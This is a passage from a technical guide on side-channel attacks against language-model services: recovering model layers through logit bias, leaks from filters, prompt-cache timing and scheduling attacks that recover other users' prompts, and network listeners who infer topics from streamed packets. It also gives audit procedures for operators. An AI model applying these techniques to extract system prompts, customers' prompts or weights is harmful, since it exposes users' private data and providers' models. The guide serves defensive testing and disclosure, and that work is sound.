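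Even when the log-probabilities are hidden, a customer who can set a token's bias can raise it until the model chooses that token, and the bias needed gives the token's score. Carlini and colleagues got 18 bits of precision this way at 3.7 queries per score, about fifteen times as many as when the log-probabilities were visible. Removing the bias setting stops the attack but also takes away a feature that customers used to block unwanted words.

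### The state in 2025 and 2026

The APIs that the 2024 attacks needed have largely gone, though sources differ on how completely. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) still describes OpenAI's interface as letting users obtain any token's log-probability by applying a bias. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives 20 log-probabilities per token as the usual maximum, while Ellis and colleagues write that most commercial providers now return only one and no longer accept a bias. Someone testing their own deployment should check what its interface returns.

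A customer who gets a single log-probability sees a score only for the token the model sampled. The first part of NightVision gets around this with odd prompts that make almost any next token plausible. It samples each prompt repeatedly until many prompts have produced the same set of tokens, which fills in a table like the one above. The last few missing tokens tend to take most of the samples.

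On 32 open models, this method estimated the width with an average error of 23 percent; it was exact for four models and within 10 percent for twelve. For models with billions of parameters, it needed more than 2 × 10¹¹ tokens. At a dollar per million tokens, that costs $200,000, and a customer limited to a million tokens a minute would need 139 days. In 2024, finding the exact width of a commercial model cost between $1 and $800. The restrictions made the attack much more expensive and less accurate, but didn't close the leak.

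Recovering more of the final layer than Carlini's team did is harder still. Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the final layer, which puts it on a sphere. The final layer stretches and rotates this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse, and Finlayson and colleagues' 2025 paper uses the ellipse's shape to recover the stretching and rotation. Fitting the ellipse takes on the order of d³ log d queries and d⁶ steps of computation for a model of width d. Finlayson's team did this for a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. For a width of 4,096, d³ alone is 69 billion queries, or 22 years at 100 a second. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) still treats this as the best known method and describes its complexity as high but polynomial, meaning that it grows as a power of the width, not exponentially.

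*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that polynomially many queries suffice to learn a whole model if its table of logits across many prompts and continuations has approximately low rank. But the proof assumes an interface that returns logits on request, and the learned model reproduces the target's behavior, not its weights. A polynomial number of queries can also be impractically large.

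Scores can expose prompts as well. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), a classifier trained on as few as 100 examples could use the 20 highest scores to guess, better than chance, details of the input that the question hadn't asked about. Because a single answer can disclose something, a quota doesn't help, and a provider has to decide who can see the scores at all.

### What a filter gives away

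OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption warns that attackers may "exploit input filtering techniques of the LLM to execute side-channel attacks" to harvest weights and architectural information. This is an odd account of side channels, because the most relevant study of what filters reveal, *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023), found several kinds of secret but not weights.

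Some services block any output that repeats the training data word for word, so any passage the model does produce wasn't in the training data. If the model keeps failing to produce a passage that should be easy to repeat, the filter is probably blocking it, so the passage probably was in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues applied this to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, using dated changes to a public software project. The filter let through every change they tested from after October 2021, which suggests that training data collection ended then.

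They also simulated a privacy filter over GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and put 1,000 private keys on its list of protected text. By guessing each key piece by piece and watching what the filter blocked, they recovered about 90 percent of the keys, at an average of about 340,000 queries per key. The model had never trained on those keys, so all the information came from the filter.

Preprocessing also leaks information. A model reads only a limited number of tokens, so a customer can work out how many tokens a piece of text takes up by testing what gets cut off. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to reconstruct GPT-2's complete vocabulary with 819,869,857 queries. This was the closest they came to recovering the model itself, since the vocabulary is arguably part of a model's architecture: its size fixes one dimension of the final layer.

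OWASP's warning is right that filters leak information, but wrong that they leak the model's weights. A filter of this kind compares text with a list, so its decisions depend on what's on the list. Even if they did depend on the weights, a yes or no carries at most one bit, so recovering 70 billion 16-bit weights would take at least 1.12 × 10¹² queries, or 355 years at 100 a second. Real filters yield much less than one bit per query. Extracting the private keys took on the order of a hundred queries for each bit.

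### Many accounts, one observer

OWASP recommends limiting the requests that a "single source entity" can make. One person can open many accounts to get around such a limit, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The table shows the effect for a quota of 10,000 requests a day.

| Secret | Requests | One account | 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone recently sent a known long document | 1 | at once | at once |
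| A 0.7-millisecond gap, with 20 milliseconds of noise | 42,500 | 5 days | same day |
| A private key on a filter's list | 340,000 | 34 days | same day |
| The final layer of ada, through the API of early 2024 | up to 20 million | 5.5 years | 2 days |
| GPT-2's vocabulary | 820 million | 225 years | 82 days |
| 70 billion weights, at 10 bits an answer | 1.12 × 10¹¹ | 31,000 years | 31 years |

The objection is largely right. A thousand accounts turn years into days, and only the largest task stays out of reach.

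Spreading requests across accounts doesn't reduce the total price, so NightVision's width estimate would still cost $200,000. Price doesn't protect against a timing test, though, because its 42,500 short requests might cost only a few dollars. Some measurements also don't transfer between accounts. If a provider keeps a separate cache for each account, opening more accounts doesn't give an outsider access to the cache that contains the victim's prompt.

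The usual defense is to look for suspicious patterns across all accounts together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats detecting model copying as a traffic-monitoring problem, in which each query looks plausible by itself and the signal builds up only over a window of many requests. If the attacker spreads the requests over a thousand accounts, the provider has to combine the windows from those accounts to detect the signal.

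Pooling query histories across users creates another leak. Debenedetti and colleagues tested Blacklight, a detector for image classifiers that stores a fingerprint of every query from every user and rejects new queries that closely resemble old ones. Anyone could submit an image and learn from a rejection that somebody had submitted it before. In a test with 1,000 images that users had sent and 1,000 that they hadn't, this method distinguished the two groups without error. Detectors of model copying at the time kept a separate history for each user, so they were useless against an attacker who spread queries across many accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that pooling those histories would create the same leak.

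A provider that protects its model this way may therefore expose its customers' prompts, shifting the harm from the developer to other people. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest rejecting a query only after a random number of similar ones, but they didn't test it. Hiding the detector's reaction from the sender probably helps more. The leak depends on the rejection, so if the detector alerts staff and lets the request through, the sender learns nothing, at least until somebody suspends the account. However, the attack continues while the staff investigate.

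Pooled detection also depends on a pattern, and a single request that checks whether the law firm's contract is in the cache doesn't create one.

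## Testing a shared prompt cache

Anyone who runs a shared cache needs to know which users can get hits on which other users' prompts. That depends first on how the server looks up prompts.

### How a server matches prompts

Serving software usually doesn't compare a new prompt with every old one word by word. It cuts the tokens into blocks of a fixed size and computes a hash for each block, a short number that in practice only the same input produces. Each hash also takes in the one before it:

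h₁ = H(block 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, block 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, block 3)

So h₃ identifies everything from the start of the prompt to the end of block 3. The chain is necessary because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "How do you do?", where the two "do"s have different keys and values. The server looks up h₁, then h₂, and so on until it finds no match. It reuses the stored results up to that point and computes the rest.

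In vLLM, a block normally holds 16 tokens, so a 100-token prompt fills six blocks, with four tokens left over. If a second prompt begins with the same 70 tokens, the server reuses four blocks, or 64 tokens. If the second prompt differs only in its first token, the server reuses nothing. Block sizes vary. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives 64 tokens for DeepSeek and 128 for OpenAI.

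SGLang, another open-source engine, stores prompts in a tree that branches where two prompts diverge, so it can reuse a match of any length. An attacker can therefore check guesses one token at a time. The attacker has to guess a whole block correctly against vLLM, and 16 unknown tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 have 10⁸⁰ possible combinations.

Suppose two companies use the same personnel assistant, which puts their entries into a fixed template. Tenant A asks for a dismissal letter for an accountant named Keller. Tenant B knows the template and tries different names in the same request.

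| Request | First block | Second block | Blocks reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant A | Template for a dismissal letter | Keller, accountant | None |
| Tenant B, first guess | Same template | Novak, accountant | One |
| Tenant B, second guess | Same template | Keller, accountant | Two |

The hashes depend only on the text, so B's second guess finds A's blocks and saves more work than the first. B learns that someone recently asked for a letter dismissing Keller. The hit doesn't identify the sender, but the text may. In practice B would struggle to detect a hit on a single block, which saves only 0.7 milliseconds on the eight-GPU server in the earlier example, but a longer entry is easier to detect.

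The operator can prevent this by putting a secret value for each tenant, called a salt, into the first hash: h₁ = H(salt, block 1). The chain carries the salt into every later hash, so B's guesses no longer match anything A sent. According to Addagada, vLLM has had a request field for this, cache_salt, since version 0.9. One reason not to use it is that much of the reuse happens between users. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a reuse rate of 25 percent between users and 7 percent within one user's requests for ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

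### What researchers have recovered

In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) reconstructed a chatbot's system prompt one token at a time. A system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions and sits at the top of every conversation. They ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model at 4-bit precision, using SGLang 0.3.0 on a server with two A100 GPUs, and attacked it over a local network. A second model proposed the next token. The attacker then compared the response time for a prompt ending in that token with the time for one ending in a token that was almost certainly wrong.

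One such comparison detected 88 percent of hits and misclassified 10 percent of misses as hits. Using ten comparisons per guess raised the detection rate to 99 percent and lowered the false positive rate to 0.3 percent. Ten comparisons take 20 requests, and the attacker needed 5.57 guesses per token on average, which gives the paper's figure of about 111 queries per recovered token.

The accuracy was 89 percent, but the attack recovered only the openings of prompts. It recovered an average of 11.58 tokens in the half of the 200 target prompts where it worked better, and the longest recovery was 81 tokens.

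The attack also needed favourable conditions. The model that proposed tokens was trained on a large collection of synthetic system prompts, and the 200 targets came from the same collection. Each measurement put the attacker's own guess into the cache, so the attacker had to clear the cache by flooding the server with unrelated requests, which aren't counted in the 111 queries. Clearing the cache also removes the target. The attacker can restore a system prompt by opening a new chat, which makes the application send it again, but has no such way to restore a customer's one-off question.

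PromptPeek, the attack by Wu and colleagues, finds the next token of a victim's prompt from the order of the server's answers instead of their timing, so it works even if response times are noisy. When requests are waiting, SGLang's cache-aware scheduler first serves the one whose opening has the longest match in the cache. The attacker sends a few candidate prompts, each with a different guess at the next token, and surrounds them with identical dummy prompts that end in an unlikely token. Once the server has processed one dummy, all the others match the cache in full. A candidate with the correct token has an equally long match and keeps its place among the dummies, while the wrong candidates match one token less and are answered last.

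The tests used a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on one A100. Wu and colleagues report success rates of 95 to 99 percent, but these include partial recoveries. With no prior knowledge, they recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts (81 percent) in full. They fully recovered only 56 of the 180 irregular prompts they took from an online marketplace.

Knowing the template cut the average number of requests per token from 126–212 to 50–132, depending on the type of prompt. With a template that asked for a fitness plan, 60 requests were enough to recover the user's gender, age, weight and height. These counts leave out the dummies. The design calls for more dummies on each side of the candidates than the server's batch limit of 16, and the experiment that counted requests tried one candidate at a time. That adds at least 34 requests to every guess, so 172 requests per token becomes about 6,000.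 Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, published by a maker of testing tools, describes a later attack that trains the guessing model with reinforcement learning and needs up to 12.48 times fewer requests per token.

PromptPeek works best on a quiet server. The length of the recovered prompts held steady up to about 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request a second. With more users, new prompts pushed the victim's prompt out of memory before the attacker had finished recovering it. Wu and colleagues didn't test a public cloud, where the attacker's requests may not reach the GPU that holds the victim's prompt.

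Zheng and colleagues attacked vLLM 0.6.2, running a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on eight A40 GPUs. Because vLLM matches whole blocks, they needed to know almost everything about the prompt in advance. They targeted a medical form with six fields in a fixed template. The template padded the disease and symptom fields to 100 characters so that later fields began at predictable places. The attacker learned likely entries from 16,000 real consultations and guessed the form field by field.

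The limits were five minutes, 5,000 requests a minute and 250,000 tokens of cache. Under these limits, the best method for the disease field identified the disease in 62 percent of cases, after about 2,250 attempts on average. Random guesses drawn from the consultation data found it in 45.5 percent of cases, so the method owed much of its success to some diseases being common. A different method did best on the whole form, recovering 12.5 percent of forms in full after about 1,090 attempts. Without the limits, the method that did best on diseases recovered 49 percent of forms in full, but averaged half a million attempts. With the limits, it recovered only 9.5 percent, which suggests that a quota can protect a long unknown text.

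Song and colleagues tested an easier case on a commercial service, in which the attacker already has the text. They built an application that summarized documents through DeepSeek's API and sent all its users' requests under one API key. One user uploaded documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. Another user, who had copies of 200 documents of interest, submitted each once and counted any answer within two seconds as a hit. This identified the first user's documents with 89 percent accuracy and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The attack did not require searching token by token or clearing the cache.

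Some services also keep a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and reuses them for sufficiently similar questions. A hit takes milliseconds instead of seconds. Song and colleagues tried to learn from GPTCache, an open-source example, whether a named person had a particular disease. They detected 81.4 percent of the matching questions with one request and 95.4 percent with five. With five requests, 15 percent of questions about the same person but a different disease produced false positives.

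### The audit of 17 providers

Gu and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether one account's prompt can change another account's response time. They designed the test to produce few false positives.

In each trial for a hit, a "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. An "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. In each trial for a miss, the attacker's account sent a new random prompt. The researchers collected 250 response times of each kind in random order and compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic is

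D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

where F(t) is the share of responses that arrived within time t. If 60 percent of the hit group and 20 percent of the miss group arrived within 80 milliseconds, D is at least 0.4. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

They required a p-value below 10⁻⁸, and an even lower one when they ran several tests. With 250 measurements per group, the p-value is roughly e^(−250D²), so D had to exceed about 0.27. A test in which the victim's account sent each prompt 25 times used about 34 million tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

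They first looked for caching within one account and found it at eight of the 17 providers. At seven of these, they also found caches shared between separate customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. Anthropic, the eighth, shared a cache only within an organization, as did OpenAI for its chat model GPT-4o mini. Both companies' documentation described this arrangement, which is good evidence that the test measured cache sharing.

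Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing the cache between organizations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the affected embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search.

The researchers couldn't extract prompts from these services because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and one wrong token ruins every later guess. They judged Song's token-by-token attack unlikely to threaten real services at the time, but thought private fields in a known template might be easier to recover.

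### From a cache hit to an architecture

The same test produced the evidence that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small is a decoder-only model. An embedding model can also be an encoder, in which each token attends to the whole text and not just to earlier tokens. A hit on prompts with different endings separates the two:

1. A Transformer processes text in layers. In the first layer, a token's keys and values depend only on the token and its position.
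2. Attention then mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and the next layer computes its keys and values from the result.
3. In a decoder, that information comes only from earlier tokens. In every layer, the keys and values of the first 4,750 tokens therefore depend on those tokens alone, and a new ending doesn't change them. The server can reuse them all.
4. In an encoder, the ending affects every token from the second layer on. A new ending makes nearly everything in the cache wrong, and the server has to start again.
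5. The embedding model answered faster when only the first 4,750 tokens matched. It must have reused work on the opening, so it can't be an encoder.

A cache of finished answers could also have saved time, but the model would then have returned the old embedding. Gu and colleagues checked that the embedding changed when the prompt's ending changed. Their argument also assumes that the model was a Transformer and that the provider doesn't knowingly reuse slightly wrong results.

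The embeddings also showed evidence of the cache. When the researchers repeated an identical prompt, ordinary responses took around 90 milliseconds and cache hits took around 35. The numbers in the embedding differed between the two by 0.0001 or less. The researchers suspect that the server stored its keys and values at a lower precision.

One channel therefore exposed both customers' prompts and the developer's design. Separating the customers' caches stops only the prompt leak, since a customer can run the architecture test from a single account. To hide the design, the provider would have to turn caching off or delay responses that use the cache.

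### An audit with two accounts

An operator can test a deployment the same way, with a sender account that puts a prompt into the cache and a prober account that checks for it. The relation between the two accounts determines what a hit means.

| Scope | Sender and prober | Meaning of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| User | The same account | Caching works, and nobody else's data leaks |
| Organization | Two users in one organization | Colleagues can check each other's prompts |
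| Application | Two users of a product that holds one API key | The product's customers can check each other's prompts |
| Whole service | Users in two separate organizations | Any customer can check any other's prompts |

The test at the user scope comes first. If it shows no hits, the method can't detect caching on this deployment, so a negative result between two users wouldn't show whether they share a cache.

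Random letters separated by spaces make good test prompts. Common tokenizers turn each letter into one token, and Gu and colleagues calculated that the probability of two such prompts sharing their first 15 tokens is below 10⁻²⁵. The prompts also contain no personal data. They should be as long as the longest prompts the deployment normally receives, and at least 1,000 tokens.

In a hit trial, the sender submits a new prompt and waits for the answer. The prober then submits a prompt with the same first 95 percent but a different ending, asks for a single token of output, and records the response time and any reported count of cached tokens. In a miss trial, the sender submits a random prompt and the prober submits an unrelated one. Gu and colleagues left the sender out of miss trials, but including it rules out the possibility that hits are faster only because the sender's request made an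 idle server active. The tester mixes the two kinds of trial in random order and never reuses a prompt across trials. If 250 trials of each kind show no difference, the tester should repeat the test with the sender submitting each prompt five times, then 25 times.

Two more controls are worth running. The first compares two groups of miss trials, which should show no difference. In the second, the prober changes the first letter of the shared opening, and the hits should disappear. If they don't, something other than a prefix cache is making the responses faster.

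The tester should decide in advance what counts as a positive. For response times, a reasonable rule is a p-value below 0.001, in the direction of faster hits, in two separate runs with new prompts. For a cached-token count, one response can be enough, because chance can't explain a count that covers thousands of random letters only the sender had submitted. A positive at the user scope is normal. A positive between organizations is a finding, as is one at the organization scope if the users aren't entitled to see each other's work. Gu and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who knows things the staff shouldn't.

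### False alarms

Most false alarms come from the test itself. If the tester repeats a prompt, it can hit the cache entry from the tester's own earlier request. If the deployment puts the same system prompt before every request, the cached-token count is above zero even for a new user, so the tester has to compare it with the count for a fresh random prompt. Testing 20 models at a significance threshold of 0.05 produces one false alarm on average.

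The two test accounts may also belong to the same customer. At most providers, two users under one billing account are in the same organization, so a cache hit between them does not show whether other customers share the cache. In August 2024, Song and colleagues surveyed 11 services by repeating identical requests. They describe no second account, so a faster reply shows caching but not sharing between customers. Their table lists Claude among the services that share a cache, but Gu's audit found no sharing between organizations on Claude.

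### False comforts

A negative result is harder to interpret, partly because the probe may be routed to a server that doesn't hold the cached prompt. When the sender submitted each prompt to OpenAI's embedding model only once, Gu's test between organizations gave a p-value of 0.41, showing no sign of a shared cache. With 25 submissions, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁹, probably because the copies had reached more of the servers behind the gateway. If only one probe in twenty reaches the right machine, as in the earlier example, the test would need about 7,400 measurements per group at a threshold of 10⁻⁸. An operator can avoid this problem by sending both requests directly to the same machine.

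Checking a single model isn't enough either. OpenAI's embedding model shared its cache across organizations at a time when the company's chat model did not.

A shared cache can also leak without a measurable difference in response times. Gu and colleagues found no timing difference between cache hits and misses at DeepSeek, although the cached-token count confirmed the hits. Song and colleagues did find one there with much longer documents. PromptPeek uses the order of the answers instead of their timing. *Where the Savings Go*, by Sun and Xiao, describes a probe that counts the server's steps, so queueing delays don't affect it. The probe mainly requires that no other tenant's request arrives during a short window around it. A tester should therefore repeat the audit at the quietest hour, when an attacker would have the best chance.

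A provider that isolates its customers' caches may not separate the people who use one customer's service. In Song's document test, the application used one key for everybody, so the provider saw a single customer. Resellers create the same problem, as Fahey found at OpenRouter. According to Promptfoo's summary, *KeyPooling* found reuse between customers in five gateway configurations that the researchers had deliberately set up to pool them. A company that tests only its direct connection to the provider would miss this sharing.

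Random letters test only the prefix cache. To test a semantic cache, the prober has to rephrase a question that the sender has asked.

### The scope that providers document

At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic documented that prompt caches were shared within an organization, and DeepSeek documented a separate cache for each user. Gu and colleagues confirmed all three policies. The account is still the usual boundary in 2026. Sun and Xiao describe salt-based isolation as stopping at the account level, which fits Fahey's results for direct connections. The tester should look up how the provider currently defines an account and keep a dated copy of that definition with the results.

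Open-source engines let the operator decide which users share a cache. By default, vLLM reuses cached work for prompts with the same opening, regardless of who sent them, and separates users only if their requests carry different salts. The version of SGLang that Song and colleagues tested also shared its cache tree among all users. A company that installs either engine for several customers should assume that the cache is shared across the whole service until a test between two customers shows otherwise.

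## Testing streamed answers against a listener on the network

Someone who listens to the network doesn't need an account with the model service, whereas a cache audit needs two. The listener might run a café's Wi-Fi, work for an internet provider or control a router along the way. They can see encrypted packets travel between a customer and the model server, but they can't read or change them, and they send nothing to the server.

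### Why size and timing survive encryption

Web services encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, which hides the content of each message, but the encrypted message is usually as long as the original plus a fixed number of bytes. An answer sent in one piece therefore reveals little more than its total length, while a streamed answer reveals hundreds of lengths because the server sends each token in its own message as soon as the model produces it.

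Suppose a health service answers "Take it with food." in five tokens, and each message carries 150 bytes besides the token. The listener sees messages of 154, 153, 155, 155 and 151 bytes. Subtracting 150 from each leaves 4, 3, 5, 5 and 1, which are the lengths of the tokens in characters, counting the space before a word. Some services repeat the answer so far in every message, in which case the listener subtracts each message's size from that of the next.

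Encryption doesn't change the timing either. The listener sees roughly the same gaps between tokens as the customer does, with some jitter from the network.

### What listeners have recovered

Many sentences fit the same sequence of token lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Was Your Prompt?* that two unknown nouns of four and five letters allow almost 800,000 combinations. They trained language models to translate token lengths into text, using a public collection of conversations with GPT-4. Assistants often open with stock phrases, so one model reconstructed the first sentence and a second reconstructed the rest, using each sentence as context for the next.

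On 10,000 test answers, Weiss and colleagues counted 54.5 percent of the first sentences as successes, but only 13.8 percent matched the original character for character. For whole answers, the rates were 38 percent and 0.3 percent. A success meant a similarity score above 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is lenient. In one success, a sentence about foods that help with mental focus and productivity came out as one about weight loss and inflammation. On captured traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft services, the success rate for first sentences ranged from 18 to 53 percent. (The paper's headline figures, 29 percent of answers reconstructed and 55 percent of topics inferred, also describe first sentences. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites them as 27 and 53 percent.)

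Weiss and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. Their model produces a plausible sentence for every answer, and the listener can't easily tell which sentences are wrong.

Timing can reveal information about a request even when a service hides the token lengths. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found that the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests twice as fast as hard ones. They then asked GPT-3.5 for either the first 50 numbers or 50 random numbers, and a classifier used the gaps between packets to tell the two requests apart with 94.7 percent accuracy. In a test of 500 queries, the classifier could identify half of the requests of one kind without a false alarm by labelling only the clearest cases.

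A real listener rarely has just two known prompts to choose between. Carlini and Nasr tested broader inferences on the ChatGPT website, using timing and packet sizes together. With GPT-4, they identified which of ten languages a story was in 49 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. They distinguished medical from programming questions with 79 percent accuracy for GPT-4 and 82 percent for GPT-4o. They don't report false alarms separately, but if the errors fell evenly on both topics, about one programming question in five would have been misclassified as medical. The topic test used only 40 questions, each asked 20 times, so the classifier may have learned to recognize the questions themselves unless training and testing used different ones.

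In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether a listener could pick out one topic from everything else people ask. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and tested their classifiers on versions of the question that hadn't appeared in training.

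The researchers scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall, or the detection rate, is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent, and guessing would have scored about 50. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent. The scores were 82 to 84 percent for Google's Gemini models, most of which sent many tokens per message, and 71 and 78 percent for Amazon's Nova models. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, the same type of classifier scored 100 percent with sizes alone and 64 percent with timing alone.

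This shows that the leak was widespread, but the task was fairly easy because few of the Quora questions would have produced an answer similar to one about whether money laundering is legal. Telling questions about money laundering from questions about tax evasion would probably be harder.

OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed fixes between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or collected their data. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a model and found full defences in only one. Its classifiers identified the topic of medical and legal conversations with about 90 percent accuracy. The paper describes OpenAI's API traffic as unpadded, so its results may not reflect the fixes.

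Software agents that call a model repeatedly also leave a pattern in their network traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded the encrypted traffic between a model and groups of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as coding or contract analysis. A classifier identified the task from this traffic with about 85 percent balanced accuracy. It still reached 66.5 or 78 percent using a single agent's traffic, depending on how the agents coordinated.

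### How speculative decoding shapes the bursts

In speculative decoding, a faster method drafts several tokens. The main model keeps the ones before the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own. With four drafted tokens per pass, each pass produces a burst of one to five tokens.

In the sentence "Avoid alcohol while taking metronidazole", the faster prediction method may get most of the opening right, so those words arrive in one burst. It is more likely to get the drug's name wrong, in which case the name arrives in several small pieces. Burst sizes therefore depend on what the answer says. Padding every token to the same length doesn't hide them, because a burst of five tokens is still five times as long as a burst of one.

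Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used these patterns to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. They recorded up to 30 answers to each question in advance and trained a classifier on the packet sizes. One of their tests used a vLLM server in the cloud, more than 1,500 miles from the client. At a temperature (the model's randomness setting) of 0.3, the classifier identified the right question 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing. At 1.0, where answers to the same question vary more, accuracy fell to 24 percent. A classifier that used only timing reached at most 14.4 percent.

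The listener also did worse when Wei and colleagues reworded the questions. Its highest accuracy for each of the three speculation methods they ran locally ranged from 19 to 40 percent. The classifier always had to choose one of the 50 questions, so these tests don't measure how often it would falsely flag a conversation about something else.

Two further attacks in the same paper require a user who sends prompts to the model. One speculation method, REST, takes its guesses from a store of existing text, which may contain a company's documents or earlier conversations. If several tokens arrive in one burst, the guessed ones must have been in the store. A user can therefore copy out pieces of the store by matching the bursts to the text of their own answer. Wei and colleagues filled a store with 120,000 conversations and extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours. Their best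 strategy was to ask the model to continue sequences they had already extracted. They report that a similar attack reveals the settings that control speculation. For example, the longest burst a user sees would indicate how many tokens the server guesses at once.

Carlini and Nasr describe an attack that requires even more access. The attacker inserts questions into the victim's own requests, such as whether a secret number begins with a certain digit, and infers the reply from its timing.

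| What leaks | What the attacker must send |
|---|---|
| Topic, language or wording of someone else's conversation | Nothing during the conversation, though practice queries beforehand help |
| Contents of a speculation store | Their own prompts, for hours |
| Speculation settings | Their own prompts |
| A secret number in someone else's prompt | Text inserted into the victim's requests, many times |

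### A capture test on your own traffic

An operator can measure the first of these leaks with test accounts and invented prompts, without recording any customer's traffic. The test traffic should take the same route as a customer's, through the same gateway and with the same streaming settings. A capture tool such as tcpdump on the test client's machine records the time, size and direction of every packet. For each conversation, the tester also logs the start and end times, topic, prompt identifier, model and date. The classifier receives only the packet data, with network addresses removed and times measured from the first packet.

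The prompts matter more than the choice of classifier. The tester picks a topic that would harm customers if it leaked and writes at least 100 questions about it. The comparison set needs a wide range of ordinary questions and some on closely related topics, which could be other infections for a service that answers questions about HIV. The tester sends all the prompts in random order, as in the earlier timing tests, and varies repeated prompts to limit hits on the prompt cache. McDonald and Bar Or did this by inserting extra spaces.

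All repeats of a prompt must stay together in either the training data or the test data, or the classifier can score well by remembering individual prompts. Pouryousef and colleagues did this with 60 prompts in six categories, training on 48 and testing on the other 12. Their classifier used only the packets that carried the answers and identified the category 67.4 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing.

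The test left out the customer's request because its length helped identify the category. The median encrypted request was 78 bytes in one category and 1,388 in another, and request traffic alone gave 51.7 percent accuracy. A real listener can also use request length, so it makes sense to report results with and without the request, though only the results without it show what streaming adds.

A poor result from one classifier doesn't prove that a service is safe. Using packet sizes from Groq's Llama 4 Scout, one of McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers scored 70 percent and another scored 97 percent. The pair also found that more training data improved the attack. The tester should try at least two types of classifier and check whether accuracy is still rising as the training set grows. As a control, the tester can train on randomly shuffled labels, which should bring the result down to chance.

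A final test set collected a few weeks later shows how long the patterns last. When Carlini and Nasr repeated their attack over a month, it kept working on Claude, weakened gradually on GPT-4 and suddenly became no better than guessing on GPT-3.5, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. A change could also introduce a leak, so the test is worth repeating after every major update to the serving software.

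### When the sensitive topic is rare

Test sets often contain about as many sensitive conversations as ordinary ones, which makes a classifier look more useful than it would be to a real listener. Precision depends on how common the topic is:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of conversations on the sensitive topic, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of other conversations that the classifier flags.

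Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is sensitive, and a classifier flags 95 percent of the sensitive conversations and 1 percent of the others. Among a million conversations, it flags 95 of the 100 sensitive ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 others. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.94 percent, are correct.

The same classifier is much more dangerous on a specialized service, where the topic is common:

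| Share of conversations on the topic | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% |

McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to traffic in which one conversation in 10,000 is sensitive. For 17 models they report 100 percent precision at detection rates of up to 20 percent, which implies that the classifiers raised no false alarms at those settings. The strength of this evidence depends on how many unrelated conversations were in the test. For four models, the projected precision falls to 10.5 percent when the detection rate rises to 50 percent. A single false alarm among about 2,340 conversations, a fifth of the Quora set, would produce that figure.

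When a test of n conversations produces no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, or 0.13 percent for 2,340 conversations. With a detection rate of 20 percent, the true precision could then be as low as 1.5 percent. McDonald and Bar Or repeated the test on five random splits of the data, which narrows the range somewhat, and advise reading the projections conservatively.

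The false-alarm rate in the worked example would have to be about 0.0095 percent for half of the flags to be right. Demonstrating a rate that low takes about 32,000 unrelated conversations without one false alarm. A tester should therefore report the detection rate, the number of false alarms, the number of unrelated conversations tested, and the precision based on an estimate of how common the topic is in the deployment.

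The leak can do harm even when precision is low. A flagged conversation in the example is still 94 times as likely as an average one to be sensitive, and an employer or a police force may investigate on that basis. A listener can also improve precision by watching the same person repeatedly. If one user in 10,000 regularly discusses the topic and the classifier flags both of the conversations it sees from a user, the chance that the flags are right rises to 47 percent. This assumes that errors are independent, but someone whose ordinary questions resemble the topic would trigger false alarms repeatedly.

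### Why a quota can't stop a listener

This leak is information disclosure rather than unbounded consumption, because it occurs even when nobody uses the service excessively. The listener learns from the victim's legitimate conversation, and could still classify the victim's question if the provider allowed each customer only one a day.

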